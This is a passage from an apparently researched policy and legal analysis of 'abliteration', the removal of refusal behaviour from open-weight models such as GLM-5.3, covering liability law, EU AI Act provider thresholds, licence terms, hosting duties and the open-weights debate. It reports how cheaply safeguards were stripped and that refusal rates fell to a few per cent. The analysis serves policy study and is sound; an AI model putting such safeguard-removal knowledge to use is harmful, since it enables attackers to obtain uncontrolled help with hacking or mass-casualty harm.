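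European law has an offence that fits more closely. A 2013 directive requires EU countries to punish the sale of programs "designed or adapted primarily" for attacking computers, if the seller intends that use. An abliterated model is certainly adapted, but prosecutors would find it hard to show that a general model, which also writes refund emails, is adapted primarily for attacks. They would also have to prove intent.

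Victims can also sue, and they need less proof than a prosecutor. They might argue that Abliteration was negligent in selling the model to strangers, or that the model is a defective product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring a product-liability claim against Character.AI over a chatbot that her son had used before his suicide. The parties later settled, so no higher court ruled on the case.

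AB 316, another California law in force since January 2026, is more directly relevant. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm, and it stops them from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously. It has no computing threshold, so it clearly covers a company that edits a model. But it removes only that defence, and the victim still has to show that Abliteration's conduct caused the harm. This is difficult if the unaltered GLM-5.3 would have given the same help and nobody kept a record of the conversation.

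A company that only rented processors to Abliteration would be harder to sue. It would know even less about the users, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most civil claims over content that others provide. Abliteration could try to invoke Section 230 too, but its own model writes the text, and courts have not settled whether the law covers such text. Section 230 doesn't protect anyone from federal criminal charges.

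Consumer law covers what the company tells its customers. If its two bans didn't work, or if the edit did more damage than the company admits on its website, the Federal Trade Commission could treat what the company says about them as deceptive.

### When an editor becomes a provider in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. An American company can be a provider if it offers a model to Europeans, and under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), access through an API counts.

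Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that every provider must document its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with large-scale dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has had the power to test models, demand corrections and impose fines.

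The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the EU AI Act on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned the safety and monitoring of models, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published training summaries.

Z.ai's summary was ready shortly before the release. Jingsheng Hengxing Technology's *The Public Summary of Training Content for the GLM-5 Family* (2026), dated 21 August, names that company as the legal provider of every model from GLM-5 to GLM-5.3. It lists the authorised representative as "N/A". Providers outside the EU normally need one, though the Act exempts open-source models without systemic risk. That exemption requires a licence without commercial restrictions, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*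 explains. GLM-5.3's licence includes a commercial restriction.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes a significant change if the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

Anthropic's edit gives an idea of where abliteration falls. An Nvidia H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If Anthropic had run such processors at full speed for all 2,200 hours, its edit would have used

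2,200 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.9 × 10²¹ operations

This is a generous estimate, since processors rarely run at full speed and calculating a refusal direction isn't training in the usual sense. For companies that can't find out or estimate the original figure, Freshfields, a law firm, gives two fallback thresholds. All three are well above Anthropic's total:

| Threshold | Operations | Anthropic's edit as a share |
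|---|---|---|
| A third of GLM-5's estimated pretraining | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.3% |
| Fallback for models with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.2% |
| Fallback for other general-purpose models | 3.3 × 10²² | 24% |

At $2 per processor-hour, an editor would have to spend about $1.3 million to pass the first threshold, compared with the $4,400 Anthropic spent. Abliteration could become a provider by this measure only if its edit used far more computing than it needed.

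The computing test may not be decisive. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says the Commission judges significant changes case by case. Someone could reasonably argue that an edit that cuts refusals from about 90 per cent to a few per cent significantly changes the risk, however little computing it takes.

The guidelines also contain a good argument for the other side. The European Commission (2025) ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities and won't exempt a model because it has safeguards, so removing safeguards presumably doesn't put a model in the systemic-risk category. The Commission does not seem to have ruled on an abliterated model.

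Even if Abliteration did become a provider, its duties would depend on whether GLM-5.3 has systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a modifier's ordinary duties cover only the modification. Abliteration might have to describe the sets of requests it used to find the refusal direction and publish a copyright policy, but its model could still refuse almost nothing. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the modifier takes on all the safety duties and must notify the Commission.

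The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. GLM-5's pretraining used about 68 per cent of that, but the Commission treats a provider's later training as part of the same model. If Z.ai used another 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations to develop GLM-5.3 from GLM-5, the total would reach the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or impact, and GLM-5.3's hacking results would be an obvious reason to consider designating it.

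These thresholds may change. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the computing threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. The Commission's own page dates the general-purpose AI guidelines to 18 July 2025. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives 18 July 2026, which is probably an error rather than the date of a new version.

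In July 2026, the EU amended the Act to ban AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The amendment also bans selling a system without reasonable safety measures to prevent this, and it gave companies until 2 December to comply. It covers images, video and audio, so it doesn't apply to Abliteration's models, which produce only text. But it requires safeguards against a specific harm regardless of how much computing power was used to train the model, and a similar rule on help with biological weapons could apply to Abliteration.

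### What GLM-5.3's licence allows

Some confusion about GLM-5.3's licence probably arose because Z.ai licenses closely related models on different terms. GLM-5.2, earlier versions and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash have the MIT licence. The full GLM-5.3 has its own licence, which the Italian technology company noze (2026), in *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method*, describes as almost word for word the MIT text with one added condition. This licence allows anyone to modify the model, run it and sell the result.

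The added condition applies to companies that let others run or fine-tune the model as a service. If such a company and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion in any 12 months, it must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. The condition also covers modified versions. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) quotes the clause in full and points out that the English text doesn't define "affiliates".

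Abliteration runs this kind of service, but nothing suggests that its revenue is near $10 billion. The licence does not ban removing refusals either, so it almost certainly permits Abliteration's business. The undefined word could matter if a very large company bought Abliteration or took a controlling stake. A big cloud company that wanted to offer an abliterated GLM-5.3 itself would need the review, and Z.ai would decide what the review involved.

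Other developers have used licences to keep more control. Brand and Lambert report that Kimi K3's licence requires companies that run the model as a service to sign a commercial agreement, and that MiniMax M3's lists prohibited uses. If Z.ai had adopted terms like Kimi's, Abliteration would have needed its permission. Such a licence can stop a registered company in California, which has something to lose in a lawsuit, but it does very little to stop criminals who download the weights.

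Z.ai would also have had to be willing to enforce it. A developer might not sue a small foreign company over a product that advertises how capable the developer's model is.

### Duties for the companies in between

Most proposals for dealing with abliterated models would put duties on the companies between a model's developer and its users. Counter-terrorism specialists have suggested that these duties should follow the whole supply chain:

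- Developers would try to remove their own model's refusals before publishing its weights, and report what happened.
- Sites that distribute models would limit access to dangerous versions.
- Hosting providers would look into customers who run models without refusals at scale.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer could run the test for a few thousand dollars. The removal would almost certainly work, so the test would be useful mainly for measuring what the edited model can do. If it can give serious help with an attack, the developer could limit the release or keep the weights private.

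Distribution sites have less information. NPR reports that the International AI Safety Report, an expert review commissioned by the British government, mentioned limits on models trained for harmful purposes. The report also warned that the same features can be used for medicine or crime, and that these uses are hard to tell apart once a model's weights are public. The developer of a popular tool for removing refusals was already preparing to keep it available if distribution sites took abliterated models down.

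In April, NCITE, the terrorism research consortium, demonstrated abliterated models to members of the House of Representatives. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said he found it frightening how easily people could get the models.

Hosting providers are the most practical place to act, because they handle every request and bill the customer. One proposal would have them run classifiers on their traffic and check customers' identities. Abliteration does little of either.

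The computing cost is probably not a serious objection, because a classifier can be far smaller than GLM-5.3 and would add relatively little to the bill. Dealing with mistakes would cost more, since someone has to review appeals from legitimate customers, who would make up most of the people blocked. A company the size of OpenAI can spread that expense over many more customers than a startup can.

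A narrow rule would be less burdensome. It could require classifiers only for the few subjects where a model might help someone kill many people, and allow verified security teams to do everything else. Abliteration says it already blocks two subjects for all customers, so it can hardly argue that any filter would ruin its product.

Privacy is a stronger objection. A provider that knows its customers' names and stores their requests has a record of who asked what, which thieves, employers or governments might want. This could discourage a reporter researching extremism or a company investigating an embarrassing break-in. But the provider could verify each customer, check requests as they arrive and then discard the text, much as OpenAI does for customers with zero retention. Investigators would then know who held the account but not what that person had asked.

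Identity checks by cloud companies would be less useful. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. If Abliteration rents its processors, such a check would identify Abliteration, a Californian company that is already easy to find, but not the people who use its models. To identify those users, a cloud company would have to require its business customers to check their own users.

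Both kinds of rule could push the business abroad. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, edit it and sell access from a country without such rules. Ejaaz Ahamadeen, an investor and podcast host quoted by Gizmodo, expects a "grey market" in models without safeguards. A foreign service might cooperate less with American police than Abliteration would. Security teams might lose a supplier they can legally sign a contract with, while criminals switch to foreign services.

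This objection is weaker for the people Abliteration probably makes most dangerous. An amateur who can't run a large model would have to find an obscure foreign service, trust it with a card number and hope that it offered what it advertised. These obstacles would barely hinder an organised gang, but they would make some amateurs give up.

A rule that applied only to abliterated models would miss much of the hacking risk, because the unaltered GLM-5.3 already helps with most attacks if the user claims to have permission. Basing a host's duties on what a model can do and what safeguards surround it would be fairer and more effective. A host that ran the official GLM-5.3 with no filter would then have the same duties as Abliteration, and one that ran a small abliterated model for writing fiction might have none.

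### The dispute over open models

The most drastic option is to restrict the open-weight models themselves. In July, news outlets reported that the Trump administration was considering banning the use of Chinese open models in the United States. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, answered with an open letter. Wright reports that Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed the letter, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not.

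Huang argued that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying the leading laboratories' prices. He also argued that open weights make effective safeguards easier to develop, because many researchers can examine the model. The economic argument is strong, and Abliteration is an example of a small company that could not have built its product without open weights.

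The argument about safeguards is only partly convincing. Researchers did learn how refusal works, and how a developer might protect it, by studying open models. But their fixes can reach only later releases and copies whose owners choose to install them. Every user would have to accept the improved version, because one unprotected copy is enough for someone who wants a model without refusals.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* observed that both supporters and opponents of open models could cite GLM-5.3 in their favor. Supporters could point out that Z.ai had delayed the weights to make the model safer. Opponents could reply that Z.ai published them anyway, and Anthropic's later tests showed how little the safeguards achieved.

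Wright thinks fear of China hides a second contest, between American companies that sell closed models and those that benefit from open ones. This seems right, since any business that runs GLM-5.3 might otherwise pay Anthropic or OpenAI. Companies on Huang's side also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells processors to companies that run their own models, Microsoft rents out computing, and Hugging Face depends on people sharing weights. These interests help explain who signed the letter, but they are weaker evidence of who is right.

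A ban on Chinese models would be a poor way to deal with abliteration. According to noze, people had downloaded the full GLM-5.3 about 94,000 times and the Flash version about 441,000 times by 2 September. Some of those downloads are repeats, but an American ban could not remove the copies people already have, and foreign attackers could ignore it.

It would force Abliteration to replace Large v2 and its cheaper DeepSeek model. But Brand and Lambert note that Google and Meta have moved to Apache 2.0, a licence that allows modification and resale. Abliteration could therefore remove the refusals from an American model and stay in business, probably with a weaker product.
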